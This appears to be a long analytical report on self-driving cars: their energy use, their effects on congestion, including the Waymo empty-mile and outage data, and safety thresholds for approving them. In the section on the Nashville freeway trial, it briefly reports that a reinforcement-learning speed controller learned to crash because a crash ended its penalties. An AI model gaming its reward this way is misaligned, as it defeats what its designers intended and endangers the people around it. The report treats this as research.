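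Software could keep to fuel-saving habits all the time, whereas people lapse. In the studies that Wadud and colleagues review, drivers who learned these habits saved about 20% of their fuel at first but closer to 10% in the long run. A Renault Clio following an ideal speed profile used up to 34% less fuel than in a real drive, but only 15% less once it had to fit in with other traffic.

Electric cars and hybrids probably have less to gain, because their motors already recover some of the energy when they brake. The ideal profile saved only 10% for a Toyota Prius hybrid. The evidence isn't consistent, though. *Estimated Bounds and Important Factors for Fuel Use and Consumer Costs* (Stephens, Gonder and colleagues, 2016), a report from US national laboratories, cites a simulation in which coordinating cars' speeds saved 10% for petrol cars and 33% for hybrids.

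Wadud and colleagues estimate that gentler driving would cut fuel use by zero to 20%. They include zero because gentle acceleration can hold up the cars behind, and some simulations found that total fuel use then stayed the same or rose. Any saving also depends on companies programming their cars to drive this way, and Tesla's "Mad Max" setting suggests that some customers prefer aggressive driving.

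### Trucks that follow closely

At high speed, a vehicle uses much of its energy to overcome air resistance. A truck close behind another meets less air resistance, and the truck in front benefits a little too. Engineers call such a line of vehicles a platoon and have measured the savings with real trucks. Wadud and colleagues report two sets of results from 2013, both for platoons of three trucks.

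| Test | Gap | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Tsugawa, at 80 km/h | 20 metres | 10% on average |
| Tsugawa, at 80 km/h | 5 metres | 15% on average |
| Lu and Shladover | 6 metres | 4% for the first truck, 10% for the second, 14% for the third |

At 80 km/h a truck covers five metres in less than a quarter of a second, so no human driver could safely keep a gap that short. The savings apply only while the trucks are in formation, so a truck that drives half its distance in a platoon saves about half as much fuel as one that stays in a platoon the whole way.

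The case for platoons of cars, the "highway trains" that Thrun promised in 2010, is much weaker. Wadud and colleagues estimate the saving by multiplying the reduction in drag by the share of energy used to overcome drag and by the share of miles driven on fast roads. Their low estimate is 20% × 50% × 33%, or about 3%, and their high one is 60% × 75% × 55%, or about 25%. The 60% drag reduction comes from vans in the middle of a tight platoon. Two saloon cars one metre apart averaged a reduction of only 10%, and few passengers would want to ride that close.

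### Smaller cars and faster ones

American cars carry 1.67 people on average, and most have at least four seats. If a taxi service sent a compact car for one or two people and a minivan only for five or more, Wadud and colleagues calculate that energy per mile would fall by 21%. It would fall by 45% with a new class of one-person vehicles. They call this very optimistic, since it ignores luggage, child seats and days when many people want a large car at once.

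Tesla's two-seat Cybercab is the first real example. *Tesla Cybercab Is Super Efficient* (Shahan, 2026) gives its official rating as 165 Wh per mile, against 230 for the Lucid Air Pure, an unusually efficient large car. The Cybercab therefore uses 28% less energy per mile. A small, light car would save energy with a person driving it too, but a two-seat taxi with a human driver could take only one passenger, so automation makes this design more useful.

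The Cybercab's reported energy use also depends heavily on the test. EVwire reports a battery of about 48 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a range of 418 miles from a federal filing. Those figures imply 115 Wh per mile, so the filing and the rating must use different test conditions or corrections. *Quantifying real-world energy use and CO2 emissions of electric vehicles* (2026) estimates that, in real driving, electric and plug-in hybrid cars in Shanghai use 36.2% more energy than their official figures.

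Higher speeds would work against all these savings. If cars no longer depended on human reactions, people might want to travel faster on freeways. Wadud and colleagues assume that they would speed up until the time saved was no longer worth the extra fuel. In simplified form, the cost of a mile at speed *v* is

*V*/*v* + *kv*²

where *V* is the value of an hour and *k* sets the cost of the fuel needed to overcome drag. The cheapest speed is the cube root of *V*/(2*k*). With time worth $18 an hour and petrol at $3.50 a gallon, the three researchers get 79 mph from a typical car's fuel use. Energy per mile would rise by 20% to 40% on freeways and by 7% to 22% overall.

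But automation is also supposed to make an hour in the car less of a burden, because passengers can work or sleep, and this weakens the reason to drive faster. If *V* halves, the best speed in the formula drops by a fifth, to about 63 mph. Forecasts that combine much faster cars with much less burdensome travel time therefore add two effects that partly exclude each other.

### What the computer and sensors use

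A self-driving computer draws power for as long as it is on, whether or not the car is moving. Its energy use per mile is therefore

(watts) / (average speed in miles per hour)

Waymo's Jaguar taxis use about 1 kilowatt (kW) for self-driving, according to InsideEVs. The table compares this with the energy an ordinary electric car needs to move, assumed in round numbers to be 250 watt-hours (Wh) per mile in town and 320 Wh per mile on a freeway.

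| Driving | Average speed | Self-driving equipment, Wh per mile | Added to the car's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city streets | 10 mph | 100 | 40% |
| Ordinary city streets | 20 mph | 50 | 20% |
| Freeway | 65 mph | 15 | 5% |

In town, the self-driving equipment could easily use all the energy that smoother driving saves. Its power use matters even more in a small car. At 20 mph, equipment drawing 1 kW would add 30% to the Cybercab's rated consumption, if the rating doesn't already include the car's computer.

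The average speed also has to include time spent waiting, because the self-driving equipment can draw power then too. Rivian, an electric-car maker, is aiming for a draw of 1.1 kW in its driverless taxis, which InsideEVs calculates as 22 kWh over a 20-hour shift. That is nearly half of a Cybercab's battery, not counting the energy needed to move the car. A company can reduce this by switching equipment off between rides.

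Slow driving can use more energy for the same reason. *Energy-Aware Lane Planning for Connected Electric Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (2025) describes a test in which a real electric car responded to simulated traffic. An energy-saving controller that never changed lanes took 1,047 seconds per trip, and one that changed lanes took 823. Equipment drawing 1 kW would use another 62 Wh in the extra 224 seconds. The lane-changing controller used the least energy overall, and the researchers ask whether slower driving always saves energy in an electric car.

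Some published figures for the equipment's energy use are much higher. InsideEVs compares the official 168-mile range of a Hyundai Ioniq 5 that Motional uses as a driverless taxi with 303 miles for a consumer version, and attributes the difference to the sensors and computers. If the batteries are the same size, the taxi uses 80% more energy per mile. In a car that normally needs 250 Wh per mile, the equipment would have to draw 6 kW at 30 mph to account for all of that increase, so extra drag, weight or other differences between the versions probably explain some of it. *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025) assumes that computing and sensing use half of the battery. If the equipment draws 1 kW and driving takes 250 Wh per mile, that would be true only at an average speed of 4 mph.

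Sensors on the roof also add drag. If they increase it by 10%, and drag accounts for 75% of the energy used at a steady freeway speed, fuel consumption rises by 7.5%. At that speed, the shape of the sensors can affect fuel consumption more than the computer's power use does.

In *Life Cycle Assessment of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Gawron, Keoleian and colleagues (2018) modelled petrol and electric versions of a Ford Focus with three sets of equipment. They counted the combined effects of power, weight, drag and data transmission, and found that the equipment raised energy use by 3% to 20%. According to IEEE Spectrum, the small and medium sets, similar to those on a Tesla Model S and a Ford test car, needed 2.8% to 4.0% more onboard power. The large set resembled the one on Waymo's old minivans.

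Gawron and colleagues found a net energy reduction of up to 9% in their main case once they included smoother driving, platooning and communication with traffic lights. If the equipment in that case added about 4%, the driving effects must have saved about 12%. With the same driving effects but equipment that added 20%, the car would use about 6% more energy than an ordinary one. Whether a self-driving car saves energy therefore depends on how much its equipment adds, and a city taxi whose equipment draws 1 kW is closer to the 20% case.

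### A billion computers

Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, estimated the emissions from the computers alone if self-driving cars became common worldwide. Their formula is

*G* = 365 × *N* × *P* × *Q* × *I*

where *N* is the number of cars, *P* the computer's power in kilowatts, *Q* the hours each car drives per day and *I* the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour of electricity. With a billion cars, 0.84 kW, one hour a day and the 2019 world average of 0.471 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the total is about 144 million tonnes a year. All the world's data centres emitted about as much in 2018.

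Data centres produced only about 0.3% of the world's emissions that year, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds. A better comparison is between the computer's energy use and the energy needed to move the car. An electric car that averages 30 mph and uses 250 Wh per mile needs 7.5 kWh for an hour of driving, so the computer's 0.84 kWh adds 11%.

How much energy the cars' computers use in future depends on whether chip efficiency improves faster than computing work grows. The researchers found that the efficiency of chips for self-driving cars was doubling every 2.8 years. They calculate that it would have to double every 1.1 years to keep the computers' emissions in 2050 at the level of data centres in 2018, if computing work per car doubles every three years and nearly all cars sold by 2050 are automated. Cleaner electricity would reduce the emissions but not the energy used.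 The researchers estimated the computer's work from its camera networks and left out the power that the sensors use, so the full load could be larger.

### How much more would people travel?

A commuter who can sleep on the way to work loses less time to a longer commute. Taiebat, Stolper and Xu (2019), in *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use*, used a 2017 survey of American households to estimate how strongly people might respond. They calculated what each household paid for fuel per mile and estimated the value of its time from its income. They then compared how far households drove as these two figures varied, allowing for family size, location and other differences.

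Driving rose by about 0.1% for each 1% fall in fuel cost, and by about 0.4% for each 1% fall in time cost. Economists call these numbers elasticities, and write them as −0.1 and −0.4. If fuel economy improves by a fraction *X* and time cost falls by a fraction *Y*, the ratio of new travel to old is

(1 + *X*)^0.1 × (1 − *Y*)^−0.4

If fuel economy improved by 20% and the time cost of travel fell by 38%, people would travel about 23% more. Energy use would then be about 3% higher than before (1.23 ÷ 1.2), which is close to the break-even point that Taiebat and colleagues report, where extra travel cancels out the fuel saving. They put the break-even at a 32% fall in time cost for the richest households and 50% for the poorest. Across all the assumptions they tested, travel rose by 2% to 47%.

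This extra travel is a form of rebound, which offsets a saving per mile. The estimate has weaknesses. Nobody in the survey had a self-driving car, and rich households may drive further for reasons the survey missed. Taiebat and colleagues make no strong claim that the estimate is precise. It also covers only people who already drive, and leaves out trips with nobody in the car.

### Why the forecasts disagree

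Wadud and colleagues use a broader measure of the cost of driving, which also includes insurance, parking and the car itself. They put this cost at 71.9 cents per kilometre, including 31.1 cents for the driver's time. If the cost of time halved and insurance fell by 80%, both within the range they consider, the total would drop by 28% to 52.1 cents. The effect on travel depends heavily on the elasticity.

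| Elasticity | Increase in travel |
|---|---|
| −0.4, about what Taiebat and colleagues found for fuel and time costs together | 14% |
| −1, the low end of a range from the Federal Highway Administration | 38% |
| −2, the high end of that range | 90% |

The first elasticity doesn't strictly apply to the broader cost, but the table shows that changing one uncertain number can move the estimate from a modest increase in driving to nearly twice as much.

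In the 2016 study's four scenarios, road energy use ranges from 45% lower to more than double. In the best scenario, "Have our cake and eat it too", platooning, less congestion and smoother driving multiply a car's energy use per mile by 0.75 × 0.96 × 0.80, or 0.58. Weaker engines, lighter bodies and vehicles matched to each trip reduce it further, to 0.23 of its original level. Car travel rises by 67%, so total energy use for cars falls to about 39% of its original level. Energy use for trucks rises slightly, so the overall cut is smaller than the cut for cars.

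If cars did not become smaller and less powerful, and travel rose by the same amount, energy use for cars would fall by only 4%. Most of the saving in this scenario therefore comes from people driving smaller, less powerful cars, and they could make much of that change today but mostly haven't.

In the worst scenario, which Wadud and colleagues consider highly unlikely, cars don't become more efficient, freeway speeds rise, and people travel much more because they mind time in the car so little. In a more cautious scenario, automation goes no further than systems that a driver must supervise, and energy use falls by 9%.

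Stephens and colleagues give even wider limits for petrol cars. Supervised systems would raise or lower fuel use by about 10%. Fully automated cars could triple it, or cut it to less than 40% of today's level if people shared rides and the cars were much smaller. The upper limit combines extreme assumptions: that everyone who now travels little would travel as much as the most active tenth of their age group, and that cars would replace all public transport, all short domestic flights and all walks longer than a mile.

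The largest part of that tripling is a 160% increase in driving because travel becomes easier. Stephens and colleagues took that figure from a 2014 paper by the three researchers who wrote *Help or hindrance?*, and they mention that the later version cut it to 60%. Using 60% would lower the limit from triple to roughly double. Time also limits how much people can drive. The average household in Taiebat's survey drove for 482 hours a year, so at today's speeds, driving three times as much would take a household about four hours a day.

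The low end of each range assumes that nearly every fuel saving is achieved, and the high end assumes that almost none are, so the middle shouldn't be read as the likely value. The result for supervised systems is the most credible because it depends least on guesses about how people will live. The systems now on sale should change fuel use only slightly, up or down.

### Electric motors and automation

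Waymo estimates that its service will avoid 161 grams of emissions per passenger-mile in 2026. With the company's assumptions of 500,000 trips a week, 4.4 miles per trip and 1.5 passengers, that comes to about 28,000 tonnes a year. Waymo attributes the saving to the service being shared, autonomous and electric, but does not show how much each contributes.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of the electric motor from the effect of automation. It uses the 24.8 miles per gallon that Wadud and colleagues give for American private vehicles in 2009, 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gallon, and the world-average carbon intensity of electricity from the data-centre comparison. The electric car in the calculation uses 250 Wh per mile and averages 20 mph.

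| Car | Grams of carbon dioxide per mile |
|---|---|
| Petrol, human driver | 359 |
| Electric, human driver | 118 |
| Electric, with 1 kW of self-driving equipment | 141 |
| The same, if smoother driving saves 10% of the energy for moving | 130 |

The electric motor cuts emissions by about two-thirds. Automation raises them by about 10%, even with smoother driving, and driving empty between passengers adds more. If the self-driving equipment used 300 watts instead of 1 kW, the last figure would be 113 grams, slightly lower than for the human-driven electric car.

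In longer-term studies, too, the effect of automation has to be separated from the effects of other changes. In his thesis, Gawron found that a fleet of electric automated taxis could cut cumulative emissions between 2020 and 2050 by 60%, or by up to 87% with cleaner electricity, shared rides and other improvements. The reduction of up to 9% in his earlier study is much closer to the effect of automation itself. Automation may still reduce emissions indirectly by making electric taxis more practical, because a taxi that drives all day recovers the higher price of an electric car sooner and can drive itself to a charger.

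To measure the effect of automation directly, researchers would need to compare driverless and human-driven taxis of the same electric model in the same city. They would need to count all the electricity, including what the cars use while empty or waiting, and divide it by the miles that passengers travelled. Waymo could supply the data for the driverless taxis by publishing its charging records alongside its mileage.

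## Would they reduce congestion?

Whether self-driving cars ease congestion depends on how far they travel as well as how they drive. A taxi driving to its next passenger, for example, takes up road space as well as using energy. Thrun based his 2010 promise only on how the cars drive, saying that cars that follow each other closely would let major roads carry more people.

### How many cars fit in a lane

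Each moving car takes up its own length of road plus the gap in front of it. The number of cars that pass a point in one lane in an hour is

*q* = 3,600 × *v* / (*ℓ* + *vT*)

where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *ℓ* is the length of a car in metres and *T* is the gap in seconds. At 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, a five-metre car with a gap of 1.5 seconds takes up 50 metres, so the lane carries 2,160 cars an hour.

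| Gap | Road per car | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 20 metres | 5,400 |
| 1.2 seconds | 41 metres | 2,630 |
| 1.5 seconds | 50 metres | 2,160 |
| 2.0 seconds | 65 metres | 1,660 |

The three longer gaps are roughly those a Nissan Rogue offers on its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). Few people could react in half a second, but a computer might, especially if the car ahead sent a radio signal when it braked.

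Most of this gain would come only once many cars are automated. Suppose human drivers stay 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead and automated cars stay 0.5 seconds behind. If 10% of cars are automated, a lane carries 6% more cars. But automated cars might be able to keep the short gap only behind other automated cars that signal their braking. In that case, if the cars are randomly mixed, only 1% of all cars can keep the short gap, and the gain is less than 1%. With half the cars automated, the gain is 43% if they can keep the short gap behind any car, and 18% if they can keep it only behind each other.

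Automation can also lower capacity. If every car left a gap of two seconds instead of 1.5, a lane would carry 23% fewer cars, and a company worried about crashes has a reason to choose the longer gap. In cities, where the driverless taxis operate, traffic lights and junctions usually limit the flow, so the gap between cars at speed matters less.

### How a jam can start from nothing

Dense traffic often breaks down before a lane reaches the flow in the table. One driver slows slightly, the next slows a little more, and cars some way back stop. The stopped patch then moves backwards along the road because cars join it at the rear and leave at the front.

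A delay in drivers' reactions is enough to make a small slowdown grow as it passes from car to car. Suppose a driver likes to keep a gap of 1.2 seconds, which is 36 metres at 30 metres per second and 33.6 metres at 28. If the car ahead slows from 30 to 28 and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to match it, the gap shrinks by 3 metres to 33, which is 0.6 metres too short. To restore the gap, the driver has to drop below 28 for a moment, so the next driver has to respond to a larger change in speed.

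If each car's dip in speed is *g* times the dip of the car ahead, the dip after *n* cars is

*A*ₙ = *A*₀ *g*ⁿ

With *g* at 1.05, a dip in speed of 1 metre per second grows to 2.7 after 20 cars and 11.5 after 50. With *g* at 0.95, it shrinks to 0.36 after 20. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass back along it.

The example also shows why closer following might not reduce congestion. Shorter gaps increase a road's theoretical capacity, but they also reduce how much delay a car can have before it must overreact. This makes traffic waves more likely unless the cars also respond faster.

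### One car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether a single autonomous car could remove a stop-and-go wave. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular, single-lane track 260 metres around, copying an earlier experiment by Sugiyama's group in which waves had appeared without any bottleneck or lane change. The drivers, all University of Arizona employees, were told to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened.

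In the first run, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds, software took control of one car's speed while a person kept steering. The software held a target speed close to the traffic's average and slowed only when safety required it. The car let a gap open when the car ahead sped up, then let it shrink when that car braked, so the drivers behind had much less to react to.

The car's target speed mattered a good deal. At 7.5 metres per second, about 17 mph, the traffic ran almost smoothly. When the researchers raised the target to 8 metres per second, it exceeded the speed of the traffic, so the car had to brake and set off another wave.

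The table compares the period when the wave was present with the best period of control in each run.

| Who controlled the car's speed | Variation in speed | Fuel per kilometre | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target chosen by observers | 81% lower | 43% lower | 14% higher |
| A trained human, with a target chosen by observers | 50% lower | 22% lower | 10% higher |
| Software, using only the car's own measurements | 55% lower | 28% lower | 3% lower |

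In the first run, the average speed of all the cars rose from about 14 to 16 mph, and hard braking fell from 8.6 events per car per kilometre to 0.1.

These figures are best cases. When the researchers returned to the 7.5 target later in the same run, the fuel saving was 32%. The highest flow of that run, 2,133 cars an hour, came after they had switched the software off, so the drivers' practice may account for some of the gain in flow. In the third run, the software made the traffic smoother but did not restore the lost capacity. Flow was 2,160 cars an hour before the wave formed and only 1,711 with the software in control.

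The evidence that one car can smooth the flow of the 20 behind it is strong, since the waves weakened under control in all three runs and returned when control ended in the two runs that tested this. The human driver's success also shows that the method depends more on patient driving than on a computer. But drivers on a ring can't overtake. On a freeway, a driver in the next lane may move into the gap ahead of the controlled car, and Stern and colleagues warn that lane changes triggered by large gaps could weaken the effect.

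### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, researchers extended this work to a real freeway. For a week, they ran up to 100 Nissan Rogues in the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, while 276 cameras recorded every vehicle along 4.2 miles of road. A neural network adjusted the speed and gap settings of each car's cruise control, and drivers from a trained group of 170 steered.

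Jang and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in a simulator that replayed speeds recorded on the same freeway. The first reward they tried penalised the controlled car's fuel use and acceleration. The network learned to crash, because a crash ended the penalties, and it also left huge gaps in front of the car. The researchers then penalised gaps that were too short or too long, but the crashes continued, and most of the networks made fuel economy worse. The crashes stopped after the team also counted the fuel used by the 24 human-driven cars behind and made the network look further ahead. The final version also tried to match a target speed, which a central server calculated from traffic further along the road.

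The simulated results depended on the traffic. The table compares the best results of one network, with 2 ways of setting the target speed, with those of simulated human drivers.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel economy | Cars per hour | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 8% better | 15% higher | 9% higher |
| Stop-and-go wave | 23% better | 3% higher | 2% lower |
| Free-flowing | | | 28% lower |

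This network slowed free-flowing traffic so badly that the researchers used another one above 60 mph. In a simulation based on real congestion on the freeway, fuel economy rose 9% with the networks controlling 4% of the cars.

There is no comparable percentage for the real road, because the researchers could not measure how the same traffic would have moved without their cars. The days were too different to compare. Tuesday, the only day without controlled cars, had bad weather. On Wednesday the server went down for about ten minutes, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day when all 100 cars ran without a reported fault.

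Jang and colleagues compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Those close behind had less varied speeds and used less fuel than those further back. On Friday, in the slower traffic, a measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres.

This fits the idea that the cars damped waves, but it has other possible explanations. Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average, because the controlled cars drive slowly to open gaps. The fuel figure measures fuel burned per second, not per mile, and a slower car usually burns less each second whether or not its speed is smooth. The researchers call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

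A separate test during the same week gives some support. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one car with a different controller, in one of the freeway's four lanes, reduced the swings in speed around it. So the effect can occur where other drivers are free to change lanes, but neither test shows that commuters got to work sooner.

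### Cruise control as sold

The cars in Nashville had special software, but ordinary adaptive cruise control, which far more people use, may make congestion worse. For *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), Gunter, Janssen and colleagues recorded how a 2015 luxury electric car followed another car, and fitted a mathematical model to its behaviour. The model was string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting, so a line of such cars would let some disturbances grow into jams, though it would damp others.

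The follow-up to that one-car study, *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), tested seven systems on sale and found all of them unstable. It also points to a remedy, cruise control that receives data from other cars, which had achieved stability in experiments even when people drove some of the cars. No car on the market offered that kind of connection at the time.

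These results are several years old and don't cover Tesla's current software or Waymo's, but they show that automation doesn't smooth traffic by default. The Nashville networks worked through the same kind of factory cruise control, so much of the difference lies in what engineers design the system to do. Carmakers have little reason to design for smoother traffic, because the benefit goes mostly to the drivers behind.

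### What people do with a car that drives itself

Extra capacity helps only if traffic doesn't grow to fill it. Congestion is very sensitive to small changes near the limit. If *D* cars an hour arrive at a stretch of road that can pass only *C*, the delay for a car that arrives after *t* hours is

(*D* − *C*) × *t* / *C*

A lane that can carry 2,160 cars an hour has no lasting queue when 2,100 arrive. If traffic rises by 10%, to 2,310 an hour, 300 cars are queuing after two hours, and a car joining the queue then waits over eight minutes.

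To find out how much more people might travel if they owned self-driving cars, researchers gave 43 households around Sacramento a chauffeur for one or two weeks (Harb, 2022, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*). The chauffeur could take people to work, fetch children or run an errand alone, much as a self-driving car might.

The households made 25% more trips, and the chauffeur was alone in the car on 85% of the extra trips. The distance their cars travelled rose by 60%, and trips with only the chauffeur made up more than half of that increase. An earlier pilot with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, *Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles*, also found sizable increases in trips and distance.

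Travel with a household member in the car therefore accounted for less than 30 of the 60 percentage points. This is within Taiebat and colleagues' range of 2% to 47%, which excluded empty trips.

The 60% figure is a rough guide at best. The chauffeurs cost the households nothing, and people with a driver for a week may save up errands for it. The effect could also be larger over several years, because a family might move further from work, which a two-week trial can't measure. Still, such a large increase is a problem for the claim that self-driving cars would reduce congestion. If traffic on the lane in the example rose by 60%, the average gap would have to fall from 1.5 seconds to about 0.9 just to prevent a queue.

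### Miles with nobody in the car

Driverless taxis already provide real figures for empty travel. Companies that carry passengers in California must tell the state's Public Utilities Commission how many miles their cars drive while waiting for a request, going to a pick-up and carrying someone. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025. The taxis made 13.8 million trips and drove 86 million miles, but carried a passenger for only 54% of those miles.

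The share began at 36% in the first month and rose as the service grew, but since mid-2025 it has stayed between 55% and 57%. The time between one Waymo passenger and the next fell to about 18 minutes, and the empty distance per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8, but the distance driven while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. Zoox's much smaller service drove a larger part of its miles empty, 57% in June 2026, according to *Operating activity* by Platform Aeronaut, a site that tabulates the filings.

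Human ride-hailing drivers are not much better. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40% of their miles are empty. A Waymo that replaces an Uber therefore makes little difference to traffic. A Waymo that replaces someone's own car probably adds to it. If *f* is the share of miles with passengers and *k* the number of passengers per trip, the distance a taxi drives for each mile that one person travels is

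1 / (*f* × *k*)

Waymo's trips averaged 1.4 passengers, so with *f* at 0.56, each passenger-mile takes 1.28 miles of driving. A private car with the American average of 1.67 people takes 0.60 miles, less than half as much. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since private cars also circle for parking and a parent who drives a child to school comes home alone, but counting this extra driving is unlikely to change which takes fewer miles.

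The effect on traffic also depends on where and when the taxis drive empty. An empty mile through the centre of San Francisco delays many people at 5 p.m. but almost nobody at 3 a.m. The companies claim confidentiality for much of what they file, and the public totals are monthly and statewide, so outsiders can't tell where or at what hour the taxis drove empty.

### Stopped in the road

A car stopped in a lane can cause more delay than one driving around empty. In a hypothetical example, ten cars a minute use a one-lane street and a taxi blocks it for two minutes, so 20 cars are waiting when it moves. If cars can then leave at 30 a minute while others keep arriving, the queue takes another minute to clear, and the stop delays the other cars by a total of 30 minutes.

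The largest case so far came on December 20, 2025, when a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's cars froze during rides across the city and held up traffic. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that they can go, and that evening the staff couldn't keep up.

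Waymo (2026) gave the commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The trouble became serious at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service 55 minutes later. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to collect the cars that didn't. Emergency crews moved two of the cars.

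Waymo points out that the total includes cars stuck in ordinary jams, so it overstates the number of blocked junctions. The company also said its cars had "successfully" handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing gives no durations. At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours.

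Human drivers made mistakes that evening too, but not all for the same reason. When hundreds of cars depend on one remote team, an event that one car cannot handle can stop many at once, when clear streets matter most. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of taxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo says it now gets an alert when requests about dark signals surge, and can notify its cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. These changes address power cuts, but they would not help much if the cars lost contact with the remote team altogether, and the December failure also disrupted mobile networks.

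A single stopped car can also do harm if it is in the wrong place. In Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance. Crash statistics leave out such delays, and hospital records wouldn't link a patient's worse outcome to the car. Crash rates are also calculated per mile, and a stopped car adds no miles, so even an hour in the middle of a junction leaves the rate unchanged.

California has a better measure, the "stoppage event", which the commission defined in a 2024 decision as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot continue without outside help. Waymo objects that it isn't always clear whether the help was necessary, and it normally treats its figures as confidential. It released those for December 20 voluntarily and said this set no precedent for its quarterly reports. To compare companies, a city would need figures from all of them, along with the length of each stop, whether the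 car was blocking a lane, and whether an emergency vehicle was waiting.

### Charging for the road, or sharing the car

A road charge could limit extra travel. In the example based on Wadud and colleagues' figures, automation cut the cost of driving, including the driver's time, by about 20 cents per kilometre. A charge of the same amount (32 cents a mile) would cancel that incentive to drive more. It would make most sense on busy roads at busy hours, because extra cars on an empty road don't delay anyone.

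Empty cars would need a higher charge, because nobody is in them to lose time in traffic. Suppose parking near an office costs $20 a day and the owner lives five miles away. Sending the car home and calling it back adds ten empty miles, which cost very little in an electric car. A charge of 32 cents a mile would add $3.20, so the owner would still send the car home. Parking would be cheaper only if the charge were close to $2 a mile.

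Sharing rides would reduce the number of cars on the road without reducing the number of journeys. A taxi that is occupied for 56% of its miles would need to carry three people on average during those miles to match the private car's 0.60 miles of driving per passenger-mile. Waymo's average stayed at about 1.4 throughout the 29 months, and Abdelhalim cites research suggesting that automation is unlikely to overcome people's reluctance to ride with strangers. Lower fares for shared trips might persuade some people to share, and a road charge would help because three passengers can split it.

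## How safe is safe enough, and who checks?

Someone has to decide whether a driverless car is safe enough before it has driven the miles needed to find out, whereas a city can adjust a road charge after seeing how traffic responds.

### Four thresholds

The simplest threshold is that the car should crash less often than the average human driver. Crash rates measure this directly, and Waymo has met the threshold for injury crashes in the five areas it reports. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than an ordinary sober adult.

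Great Britain has chosen a higher standard. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads that are safer than they would be without the cars. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, the government proposed to require that standard and nothing stricter. Companies had told it that nobody could define or measure a higher one, and it feared that a stricter rule would delay the benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted the cars could meet this one.

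Nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers, so the government wants to judge how the car behaves, such as whether it obeys the Highway Code, anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

A self-driving car that behaves well in a test may still crash too often on the road. An examiner can assume that a person who stops for pedestrians also knows not to drive on with one under the car, but can't assume this of a self-driving car. A Cruise taxi drove on with a woman under it because it had lost track of her.

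The government decided against a numerical target. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, police crash data are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a car. The government will instead publish a yearly report on how the cars perform. This is reasonable, but it means the evidence will come from the first passengers and everyone who shares the road with them.

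Engineers and lawyers often use a third threshold, the absence of unreasonable risk, which has no fixed number. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how likely and severe the harm is, and on what the company could have done about it. This threshold covers faults that don't show up in an average. For example, Waymo's taxis could pass stopped school buses for months without affecting their crash rate, but the risk was unreasonable because the company knew about it and could have kept the cars away from schools.

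Average risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 people in cars and 200 pedestrians die in a year. If automation cuts deaths in cars by 20% and raises pedestrian deaths by 30%, the total falls from 1,000 to 900, but 60 more pedestrians die. The British draft tells companies to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Waymo's injury crashes are lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so its record shows no sign of such an increase.

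### Should cars go on sale when they are only slightly safer?

In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) argued against waiting until automated cars are nearly perfect. They modelled American road deaths if the cars were allowed once they were 10% safer than the average driver, and if they were allowed only once they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any of the conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over the shorter term, early release saved more lives "in nearly all conditions" (quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*).

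As a case for releasing real cars, the argument depends on four premises:

1. The cars really are safer than the average driver when they go on sale.
2. They replace human driving without adding much travel.
3. They keep improving at least as fast as they would have in testing.
4. Early crashes don't put people off the better cars that come later.

Nobody could check the first premise in time. By the formula Kalra and Paddock had published a year earlier, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Even showing a 10% reduction in injuries would take more than 700 million miles, well over twice Waymo's total. A regulator who tried to apply a 10% rule would in practice be relying on simulation and the company's assurances.

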